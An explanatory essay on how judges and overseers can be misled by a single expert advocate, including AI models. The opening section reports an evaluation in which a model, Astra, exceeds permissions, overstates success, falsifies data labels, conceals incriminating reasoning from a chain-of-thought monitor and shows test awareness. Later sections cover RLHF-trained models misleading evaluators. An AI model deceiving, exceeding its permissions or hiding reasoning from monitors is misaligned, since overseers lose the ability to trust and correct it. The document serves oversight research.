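OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. It flagged 13.62% of the tasks at severity 1 or 2, and 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. For Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 19.46% and 0.135%.

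These figures cover 11 categories of misbehaviour, including deception and concealed uncertainty but also others such as searching for credentials, so they are not rates of misreporting. Misreporting may make up a good part of the 13.62%, since OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as examples of low-severity cases. The serious flags seem to be mostly for other kinds of misbehaviour, since OpenAI's examples involve Astra exceeding its permissions.

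The monitor could also have missed cases. It relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect misbehaviour that has become harder to see. The monitor was also meant to detect misaligned conduct, so it might not have counted sincere false statements.

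The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and outside customers may use the model differently. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The drop in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, but that check misses any awareness that a model does not write down.

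Other tests in the same document are even less informative about ordinary use. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing mistakes, and it warns that the error rates will be much higher than in normal traffic. This sample has the same gap as the recall studies, because it leaves out conversations in which no user noticed a mistake.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and Sol on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or held back a correction. This is worrying for a judge who can only question the advocate, though the evidence comes from an artificial scenario and a small number of cases.

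Headline rates can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) traced changes to the hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch announcement, which measure how often a model states false things as fact. On launch day, Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, so a judge would be unwise to treat either version's figures as base rates.

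### One model in place of many speakers

Even a reliable rate of lying for a model would not mean the same thing as a rate for people, because human lies come from many speakers who mostly act independently, whereas copies of one model share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 reviewers face the same question, and each consults a different expert with a 2% chance of giving a wrong answer. If the experts' errors are independent, about 20 reviewers will hear a wrong answer, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30.

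Now suppose all 1,000 consult the same model, which gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on 2% of such questions. The expected number of reviewers who get a wrong answer is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Asking a colleague who used the same model would not reveal the error. Real models fall between these extremes because their answers vary between conversations.

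When users of the same model are exposed to the same fault, a single discovery can lead to a warning or correction for everyone, whereas exposing one human liar does nothing about the others. But someone has to discover the fault first, and agreement between the model's users can make it less likely that anyone looks.

The survey average hid the prolific liars, and an average can likewise hide a model's faults if they cluster in certain situations. OpenAI tests one such situation by giving models a task that normally needs a search tool, making the tool unavailable, and checking whether they admit they lack it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. A user who had only seen Sol work with a functioning tool would have had no warning of this, however many good answers it had given. A judge who has found a model right nine times therefore has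 good reason to trust it on a tenth question of the same kind, but less reason to trust it on a different kind.

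## Theory of how a lone advocate exploits a believing judge

In 2001 Park and Levine put the link between a judge's accuracy and the base rate into a formula, now called the Park–Levine model:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Bond and DePaulo's judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If 90% of messages are true, such judges will score 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%, or 59.6%. If only 10% are true, they will score 48.4%. Accuracy rises 1.4 points for every ten-point rise in the share of truths.

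The formula holds for any set of verdicts because it only averages two accuracies. It becomes a prediction only when we assume that those accuracies stay the same whatever the mix of truths and lies. If judges noticed that nearly everyone was lying and grew suspicious, overall accuracy would no longer change in a straight line with the proportion of lies.

Levine, Kim, Park and Hughes tested this in 2006. Serota (2011) describes the experiment in *Marketing Deception*. Each group of participants judged eight taped interviews, and the number of truthful interviews varied across groups, covering every value from zero to eight. Accuracy rose with the number of truths, and the model's predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the results.

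Serota then repeated the test with marketing claims, using 54 groups that each judged eight claims. The fitted line rose from 52% accuracy when no claim was true to about 65% when all eight were. A curve fitted better, accounting for 94% of the variation in accuracy between mixes of true and false claims, compared with 78% for the line. This is weak evidence against the model, because a curve has an extra parameter and there were only nine mixes, but it hints that people adjusted somewhat to what they were reading. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues found straight-line effects in three further experiments (with 120, 205 and 243 participants), whether the judges questioned the speaker or only watched.

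Researchers disagree about what the line shows about people's ability to detect lies. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to the communication researcher Judee Burgoon, defends the view that truth bias makes people insensitive to deception. Burgoon's rival theory holds that people do notice it. A straight line can't settle this, because judges who were right about 90% of truths and 80% of lies would also produce one, with a gentle slope, and they would be excellent lie detectors. The slope is the gap between the two accuracies, so it reflects the criterion (c), and the line is flat exactly when c is 0.

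The same arithmetic applies to language models that grade other models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the share of answers a judge marks correct differs from the share that are correct, unless the judge is perfect. The share marked correct equals tH + (1 − t)F, where t is the share of true claims and H and F are the acceptance rates for true and false ones. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would accept 60.2% of claims when 90% are true and 53.8% when 10% are. An overseer who watched only the acceptance rate would see it fall by about six points when the share of true claims fell by 80 points.

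### The best criterion for a judge who cannot check

In *Judging Truth*, a review of how people decide what to believe, Brashier and Marsh call it rational to presume truth where most claims are true, but add that this can leave people credulous. With signal detection theory, one can calculate how strongly a judge should presume truth.

Suppose accepting a false claim costs A and rejecting a true one costs R. The judge has an impression x of how well supported the claim is. Accepting is the better choice when the expected cost of accepting is lower than that of rejecting:

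P(false | x) × A < P(true | x) × R

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on how much more often true claims than false ones give the impression x. The judge should accept when

(frequency of x among true claims) / (frequency of x among false claims) > [(1 − t)/t] × (A/R)

If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, with centres d′ apart, and x is measured from the midpoint between them, the ratio on the left is e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

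c* = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − t)/t) × (A/R) ]

The base rate and the costs multiply. The division by d′ means that a judge who is worse at telling claims apart should lean further towards whatever the base rate and costs favour.

Suppose an advocate is right 90% of the time and the judge has a d′ of 1, which is far better than people manage in lie-detection experiments. If both errors are equally bad, the optimal criterion c* is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. If accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, that ratio cancels the base rate and c* is 0.

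| Policy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy, 90% of claims true | Accuracy, 50% of claims true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Best when both errors cost the same | 99.7% | 95.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Best when a false acceptance costs nine times as much | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |

When the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best possible judge accepts almost every claim. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, this judge rejects about eight and catches four or five of the false ones. That is only about a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than accepting everything unheard. Even a more discerning judge, with a d′ of 2, would do best by accepting 54% of the false claims. With the d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found, c* is about −9, and the judge should accept practically everything.

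The lenient policy works well only if the judge is right about how often claims are true and how harmful each kind of error is. If half the claims became false and the judge did not notice, accuracy would fall from 90.1% to about 52%. If 90% of claims were still true but accepting a false claim were nine times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the errors in 1,000 claims would do about 863 units of harm under the lenient policy and 555 under the strict one, counting each rejected truth as one unit. The strict policy also does considerable harm, since it rejects 278 true claims to stop 69 false ones.

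So credulity can be rational on average and still let an overseer miss the errors that matter. An overseer with 90% accuracy may catch fewer than one false claim in twenty. A judge in Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies was in a similar position, since the expert model was right up to 88% of the time. The harm from a mistake also varies from claim to claim, so a single criterion set for the average claim will be much too lenient for the few where a mistake would be disastrous.

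### What happens when the advocate gains from being accepted

The derivation assumes that some share of claims is false and that the judge's policy does not affect that share. This assumption does not fit an advocate rewarded for acceptance, because the judge's policy then determines which claims earn the reward.

Under the lenient policy, the judge accepts 99.7% of true claims and 95.5% of false ones, so being right raises the advocate's chance of reward by about four percentage points. If finding the right answer takes any real effort, guessing plausibly may be the better strategy. Under the strict policy the difference is 38 points, the largest that any criterion can produce for a judge with a d′ of 1. The lenient policy works best for a fixed stream of claims of which 90% are true, but it gives the advocate very little reason to make true claims, so that share may fall.

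Rewards for acceptance can also make false claims more convincing. A judge's d′ depends on the kind of false claims presented, and the errors of an advocate with nothing to gain may be fairly easy to spot. An advocate who learns which arguments succeed will keep making the false claims that resemble true ones. Suppose this raises the average impression of a false claim by half a standard deviation and leaves that of true claims unchanged. The strict judge, keeping the same threshold, now accepts 50% of false claims instead of 31%. The lenient judge, who already accepted nearly all false claims, accepts 98.6%.

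According to Brashier and Marsh's review, people treat a statement that is easy to process as more likely to be true, a habit that a lone advocate might exploit. The habit is reasonable because people usually hear the correct version of a fact more often than any particular wrong version. But experimenters can also make a statement feel easy to process by repeating it or printing it in high contrast. People are also readier to accept a claim when it appears with a related photograph that proves nothing. An advocate does not have to understand these effects to benefit from them. If a developer keeps whatever a judge accepts and discards the rest, the selection will favour such features even if nobody intends to deceive.

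People can unlearn these habits. Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which participants stopped treating easy-to-read statements as truer, or even began treating them as less true, after feedback showed that ease of reading had become misleading. An overseer who cannot check claims gets that feedback long after the verdict or not at all. The theory gives only the direction of the pressure, so experiments are needed to show how far training against human evaluators produces false but convincing answers.

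### How a prosecutor can persuade a fully rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an advocate can exploit even a judge who is not too credulous. In its example, the judge makes no reasoning mistakes and knows exactly what the advocate is doing.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50%, the judge is assumed to side with the prosecutor.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the result fully and honestly.

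The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, and half of the people convicted are innocent.

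No investigation could produce convictions in more than 60% of cases. Bayes' rule requires that the judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all possible results, equal the 30% the judge started with. The judge convicts only if that belief is at least 50%, and it can't fall below 0% in an acquittal. If 60% of cases end at 50% and the rest at 0%, the average is already 30%, so more convictions would push it too high. In general, if a share p of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least q to convict, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in a share p/q of cases, or in all cases if p is at least q.

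The prosecutor's evidence doesn't make the judge more accurate. Convicting 60 of every 100 defendants and acquitting the other 40 is right 70% of the time, the same as acquitting everyone. The judge accepts all of the true accusations and 43% of the false ones, which looks like credulity if one sees only the verdicts. This pattern comes from the evidence, which the prosecutor has made as imprecise as possible while still persuading the judge to convict.

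A stricter judge does better here, in a way the earlier calculation would not suggest. Robertson extends the example to a judge who considers convicting an innocent defendant worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose the judge values each right verdict at 1, acquitting a guilty defendant at 0, and convicting an innocent one at −2. This judge convicts only when guilt is at least 75% likely, so the prosecutor can obtain at most 40 convictions, of 30 guilty and 10 innocent defendants. False acceptance falls from 43% to 14%, and the judge still convicts every guilty defendant.

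When claims came from a fixed stream, a stricter criterion always made the judge reject some true ones. Here it doesn't, because the prosecutor responds by running a better investigation. This is an argument for demanding more from an advocate who can supply more, but not from one who has already given the best evidence available.

Robertson also shows that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing precisely how averse the judge is to wrongful convictions. A prosecutor who designs the investigation for a judge who demands 50% certainty of guilt, but faces one who demands 75%, gets no convictions. A cautious prosecutor who is unsure of the judge's standard might therefore provide clearer evidence.

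A high base rate makes the advocate's work even easier. If 90% of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict without hearing any evidence, and the prosecutor would have no reason to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that an advocate can gain from providing information only if the judge would not already do what the advocate wants. An expert whom a judge trusts by default may likewise have little to gain from showing evidence.

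### When the report cannot be trusted

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example rests on three main assumptions. Both sides know how many defendants are guilty, the judge sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor can neither distort nor conceal the result. The last two fail when an expert describes a document the judge has not read, because the judge does not see how the expert searched the document, and the expert can decide what to report after finding out what is in it.

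The first assumption is also doubtful. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how many defendants are guilty, facing an experienced judge who does. With an overseer and an expert model, the reverse could easily be true, and the overseer might not know how often the model is right. That is more dangerous, because a judge who wrongly believed that half of all defendants were guilty would, under the same tie-breaking rule, convict all 100 without any evidence, including the 70 who are innocent.

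*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption that reports are honest. In its example, a central bank publishes its official report with some probability, and otherwise releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. The reader cannot tell which has happened. Applied to the prosecutor, the same idea would mean that the prosecutor can secretly replace the report with "incriminated" in some share of cases, and that the judge knows that share.

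If the share of replaced reports is three-sevenths (about 43%) or less, the prosecutor loses nothing, and the judge still convicts 60 defendants out of 100. The investigation can be more accurate because the replaced reports already incriminate some innocent defendants. At exactly three-sevenths, the investigation can be perfect, because replacement alone incriminates 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. Above that share, reports incriminate so many innocent defendants that an incriminated defendant's probability of guilt falls below 50%, and a rational judge acquits everyone. A rational judge can therefore keep convicting when a large minority of reports are worthless, then stop altogether after a small further loss of trust.

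A judge who overestimates the prosecutor's honesty loses this protection. Suppose the prosecutor replaces every report with "incriminated," but the judge thinks this happens in only three-sevenths of cases. The judge still takes each report to mean a 50% chance of guilt, and so convicts all 100 defendants. The prosecutor could get at most 60 convictions from a judge who knew how often reports were replaced.

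### Facts the advocate can hide but not fake

Economists have a more optimistic theory for advocates who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in 1981. Suppose a seller has a certificate giving a product's quality as a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge it, and the buyer pays according to the quality they expect.

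If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a quality of 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing their certificates. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 start showing theirs. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, so sellers with a 2 show theirs too. In the end only sellers with a 1 stay quiet, and buyers know this, so a buyer can learn the quality from a single seller, even though that seller is self-interested.

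The argument depends on buyers treating silence as a sign of low quality. If a buyer still assumes a 3 when shown nothing, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent, and the buyer will overestimate their products by 1.5 on average. Unlike a buyer who distrusts everything, a sceptical buyer in this sense fully believes every certificate and doubts a product only when no certificate is shown. That doubt is justified because the weak products are the ones without certificates.

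Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when a decision maker needs competing parties. If the decision maker reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant and knows what the party wants, competition may be unnecessary, because scepticism alone forces disclosure. Competition can make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication or information, but it is "not generally sufficient". It does work, for example, when the parties' interests are opposed enough.

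Opposition matters because it can bring out evidence that a lone advocate would omit. Suppose one expert in the accident inquiry argues that the driver was at fault and another that the brakes were. The first will quote the page on which the driver admits to being tired, and the second will quote the page on the brakes, so even a reviewer who believes every quotation and never wonders about omissions will see both. But if a third page has evidence that the road surface was to blame, it weakens both cases, so neither expert will quote it and the reviewer won't learn of it.

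Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding parties can leave the decision maker worse off when disclosing a verifiable fact is burdensome. Under some conditions, each party then discloses less when others disclose more. When hiding or falsifying information is burdensome instead, one party's honesty can encourage honesty in the others. The benefit of a second advocate therefore depends partly on whether disclosure or concealment is burdensome.

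*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether real people are sceptical enough about silence, using a simple game in which senders held private information and could disclose it or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure was incomplete, although the theory predicts that it should be nearly total.

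The participants' stated beliefs help explain why. Receivers acted on what they believed about undisclosed information, and many were not sceptical enough about it. Senders took advantage of this credulity by deciding how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' error was failing to draw a conclusion from silence, since nobody in the game had told them anything false.

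Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. It is therefore less of a concern in markets where buyers soon learn what they bought than for an overseer who never reads the document and might judge a hundred experts without learning what they left out.

### An expert whose claims cannot be verified

In the disclosure models, the judge can verify what the advocate shows, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the advocate is committed to an honest report. An expert who only makes assertions offers neither safeguard. Frechette (2017) combines these cases in one experimental game. A sender announces a plan for reporting the colour of a ball, learns the colour, and may then secretly revise the plan. The message follows the original plan with a set probability. Full commitment with unverifiable messages gives Bayesian persuasion, and no commitment with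 verifiable messages gives disclosure. No commitment with unverifiable messages gives what economists call cheap talk.

Cheap talk from an advocate who always wants acceptance should carry no information. If some wording made a rational judge more likely to accept a claim, the advocate would use it for true and false claims alike, and the judge, expecting this, would learn nothing from it. The judge would have to rely on the base rate, rejecting every claim from an advocate who is right 30% of the time and accepting every claim from one who is right 90% of the time. Rationality therefore protects the judge from an advocate who is usually wrong, but an advocate who is usually right can still get occasional false claims accepted.

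This conclusion is too bleak for most arguments, because false claims are often harder to defend. To defend one, the expert may have to invent details and keep them consistent under questioning. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* bases a theory of legal evidence on such differences. In the model, the law sets a party's fine according to the evidence the party presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Evidence can then discourage bad behaviour even if it can be faked, and Sanchirico argues that unfakeable evidence, even when available, is unlikely to be the best choice.

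The model concerns the regulation of conduct, so it applies only loosely to expert argument. But it suggests that a judge should ask for things that are easy for an honest expert to provide and hard for a dishonest one. Fluent prose is a poor test because a language model can write it about as easily for the wrong answer as for the right one.

Many consultancies fall between cheap talk and disclosure. Where software marks quotations as verbatim, as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, the reviewer can verify the quoted words but not the expert's account of what they mean or what else the document contains. Under the disclosure theory, the reviewer should ask why an expert who blames the driver has quoted nothing about the brakes, and should assume the worst, because an expert with a favourable page would have shown it.

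That inference is sound only if the reviewer knows that the inquiry examined the brakes and that the expert read that part. Otherwise, an honest expert with nothing to quote looks the same as a dishonest one hiding a page, and assuming the worst means rejecting both. The expert cannot easily prove that no such page exists, because that would mean handing over the whole document, which the reviewer needed an expert to avoid reading.

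## Experiments in which people judge a lone expert

In 2023, Michael and colleagues put people in almost the same position as the reviewer in the accident example and measured how often a skilled expert could mislead them.

### Judging a story without reading it

Each question was about a science-fiction short story averaging about 27,700 characters. The judge saw the question and two possible answers but never the story. The consultant had the story and argued for the answer the researchers assigned, which was right half the time, as the judges knew. General knowledge helped little with invented plots, and in the study's debates 91% of judges started with an estimate between 45% and 55%.

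In each round the consultant could write up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotation. The judge replied, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or went on to another round. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily. Judges learned the right answer after every session, so they could improve with practice.

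The same 19 people served as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six were members of the research team. They were probably more persuasive as experts, and more alert as judges, than most people would be.

Judges were right in 74% of the 96 consultancies with human experts and in 84% of the 154 debates. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also began running consultancies several months after the debates, so the two sets of sessions differ in more than whether the expert had an opponent.

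When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted about 88% of right answers to reach their overall accuracy of 74%. Those two rates give a discriminability (d′) of about 1.4, roughly six times what Bond and DePaulo found in lie-detection experiments. People are evidently much better at judging an argument with quotations than at judging whether a stranger is lying.

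The judges still leaned towards belief, accepting about 64% of the answers they heard although they knew that only half were right. This counts as truth bias by Levine's measure, but it need not be a mistake. A consultant who chooses the quotations has some of the power of the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who could sway even a fully rational judge.

Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying "50%" at once and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the average by at most about 0.2. Confident errors therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the judges' accuracy.

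Michael and colleagues also read through the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer, about 25 of which involved human consultants. In 52% of these, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the consultant had exploited the judge's mistaken intuition, and in 20% the judge had missed a clear argument for the right answer. Rhetoric and style were a factor in only 8%. A session could have several causes. The most common problem was therefore missing evidence, which a more suspicious judge would still have lacked. Some judges did extract the decisive passage by careful questioning, but that requires some idea of what to ask for.

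### Why a fixed truth bias does not fit

The researchers also ran 76 consultancies with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the consultant. Judges were right 80% of the time, but the pattern of their errors reversed. They were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
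| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |

If people had a fixed tendency to believe, they would judge right answers more accurately than wrong ones, whoever was arguing. Here judges from the same small group, facing the same odds, leaned towards belief with human consultants and towards disbelief with GPT-4. The gap between 87% and 74% could be chance, because each figure rests on only about 38 sessions. The contrast between human consultants and GPT-4 is better supported, since judges accepted 40% of wrong answers from people and 13% from GPT-4, a difference of about three standard errors.

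Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly. A judge who caught it in an obvious falsehood, or drew out a good argument for the other side, could be fairly sure that its answer was wrong. In truth-default theory, a clumsy lie like this is a trigger for suspicion. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, there was nothing to catch, but the judge could never be certain of that and remained doubtful.

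Judges may have held GPT-4 to the same standard as human consultants and found that it met that standard less often, even though the criterion (c) rose. Because c is measured from the midpoint between true and false claims, it also rises when a consultant argues poorly for both. GPT-4 did argue poorly for both. It quoted less than half as much per round as human consultants, and 26% of what it quoted was repetition. Whether or not judges also demanded more from GPT-4, how much people believe depends heavily on the advocate, so an acceptance rate measured with one advocate is a poor guide to the rate with another.

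### What happens as advocates become more persuasive

If judges resisted GPT-4 because it lied badly, a better liar should mislead them more often. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied this with similar questions about stories the judges couldn't see. They made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing.

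The human judges were 21 paid annotators, who got no feedback after training. When GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was the advocate, the judges were right 78% of the time in consultancies and 88% in debates. People who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time, so even a consultant that was wrong half the time helped on average. Judges did badly when the consultant was wrong, and their most common error was again failing to draw out key quotations.

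The researchers measured the effect of increasing persuasiveness using GPT-4-Turbo, rather than people, as the judge. When they selected each consultant's argument from more versions, consultants persuaded the judge more often. The increase was larger for consultants arguing for wrong answers, so the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on incorrect ones.

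Part of this decline is arithmetic. In an assigned consultancy, a judge who always agrees must score exactly 50%, so accuracy has to approach 50% as agreement approaches 100%. The researchers' fitted trend line includes this end point. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and later accepts 97% and 80%. Accuracy falls from 65% to 58.5%, but d′ stays almost the same. The result shows that more persuasive consultants make a judge's verdicts worse, but not that the judge has become less able to tell right from wrong.

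*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judged the output of small models before and after RLHF training, which used stand-ins for human approval as the reward. In two settings the models answered questions about a long passage, and in a third they wrote programs. The people judging the answers had the passage but only three minutes to use it. The programmers judging the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

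To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated false acceptance only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

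The models hardly became more accurate. Evaluators mostly became worse at telling good outputs from bad ones, as one would expect if training makes false claims resemble true ones. If they had simply become more trusting, they would also have accepted more correct outputs, and approval would have risen more than errors. In programming, approval and errors each rose by about 14 percentage points. In the first reading setting, approval rose by 6 points and errors by 15.6, which implies that evaluators accepted fewer correct answers than before.

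In Wen and colleagues' account of how this happened, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model was consistent and invented more plausible evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, so laziness does not explain the change.

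Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers, was not given the stories. Under these conditions, the model could learn only to make its answers sound right.

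When they fixed these faults in the setting with general preferences and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Their objections to the programming result are also weaker, because the code cut off only about a third of the problems.

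*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of this critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that cutting inputs short is common when computing power is limited.

Withholding the story from the reward model suits the question here, because the reward model then resembles a judge who has not read the document. But an advocate that has not seen the story does not resemble an expert, and it loses what is often the easiest way to be convincing, which is to be right. The human results still show that people accept many more false claims from a model that has learned to sound right. It is unclear how often normal training produces such a model.

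These results come from models that developers have long since replaced. More recent experiments have used stronger advocates and paid more attention to what judges already believe.

### A stronger advocate and judges with beliefs of their own

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them but concluded they were not viable.

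The analysis covered 507 human judgements from five experiments, with each participant judging one case. Participants chose between the two statements and reported their confidence, went through three rounds of consultancy or debate, and then answered again. Only 80 people took part in the consultancy and 92 in the comparable debate.

| Setting | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
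|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57% | 73% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |

After the consultancy, people were no more accurate but much more confident. Confidence rose about as much among those who started with a false belief about the general topic as among those who started with a true one. An overseer who took this confidence as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled.

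Accuracy was unchanged even though 34 of the 80 people switched answers, 18 from the right statement to the wrong one and 16 the other way. If the consultant argued for the wrong statement about half the time, around 40 people would have started out disagreeing with the consultant, so 34 switches is a lot. If all of them were towards the consultant's answer, it persuaded roughly 85% of the people who had disagreed. This is an upper estimate, because some people may have switched away from the consultant's answer.

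Final accuracy near 50% also means that people accepted true and false claims at about the same rate, so d′ was close to zero, compared with about 1.4 in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies. The difference could come from the advocate's skill or from the judges' circumstances. Michael and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, practised over many sessions and learned from their mistakes. Carro and colleagues recruited people online for a single case, gave them no source text and told them not to look anything up. With only 80 people, the margin of error on the final accuracy is about 11 points either way, so the true d′ could still be moderate.

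The advantage of debate is also less certain than it looks in the table. The gain within the debate group was statistically significant, but that group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group. Its final accuracy was nine points higher, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared consultancy and debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views, unlike supersonic flight policy. The researchers chose 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited judges whose prior beliefs were strong and varied. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved people's accuracy less in that study than in their own, although their judges started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

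Strong prior views make credulity harder to measure. A judge who distrusts vaccines may reject a true claim in favour of vaccines, which could look like careful scepticism, and accept a false claim against them, which could look like gullibility. Agreement with the advocate indicates credulity most clearly when the judge started out neutral or disagreed.

Prior beliefs are easier to control in a model. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, then had it judge the same consultant. It made 200 judgements in each condition.

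| Belief given to the model judge | Right before consultancy | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% | 75% |
| False | 11% | 21% |

The consultant lowered accuracy in the group that started at 92% and raised it in the group that started at 11%. Both shifts happened because a consultant who is right half the time pulls any judge who trusts it towards 50%. Neither group reached 50%, so the model gave the consultant some weight without simply obeying it. When no belief was planted, the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. A test that used only judges with false beliefs would have made consultancy seem to improve accuracy.

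Debate had the opposite effect on this model, moving each group slightly further towards the belief it had been given, though neither change was statistically significant. The model also became less confident after consultancy, whereas people became more confident. The planted beliefs are a weakness of the test, because the model's instructions were both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. Some of the movement may reflect how the model balanced the two.

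### One model arguing both ways

So far, judges have mostly had reason to expect deception or have had to choose between two competing answers. People who talk to a chatbot usually get neither hint. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly told to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the analysis included only those who started between 25 and 75.

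The researchers ran three experiments with different versions of the model:

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Most safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
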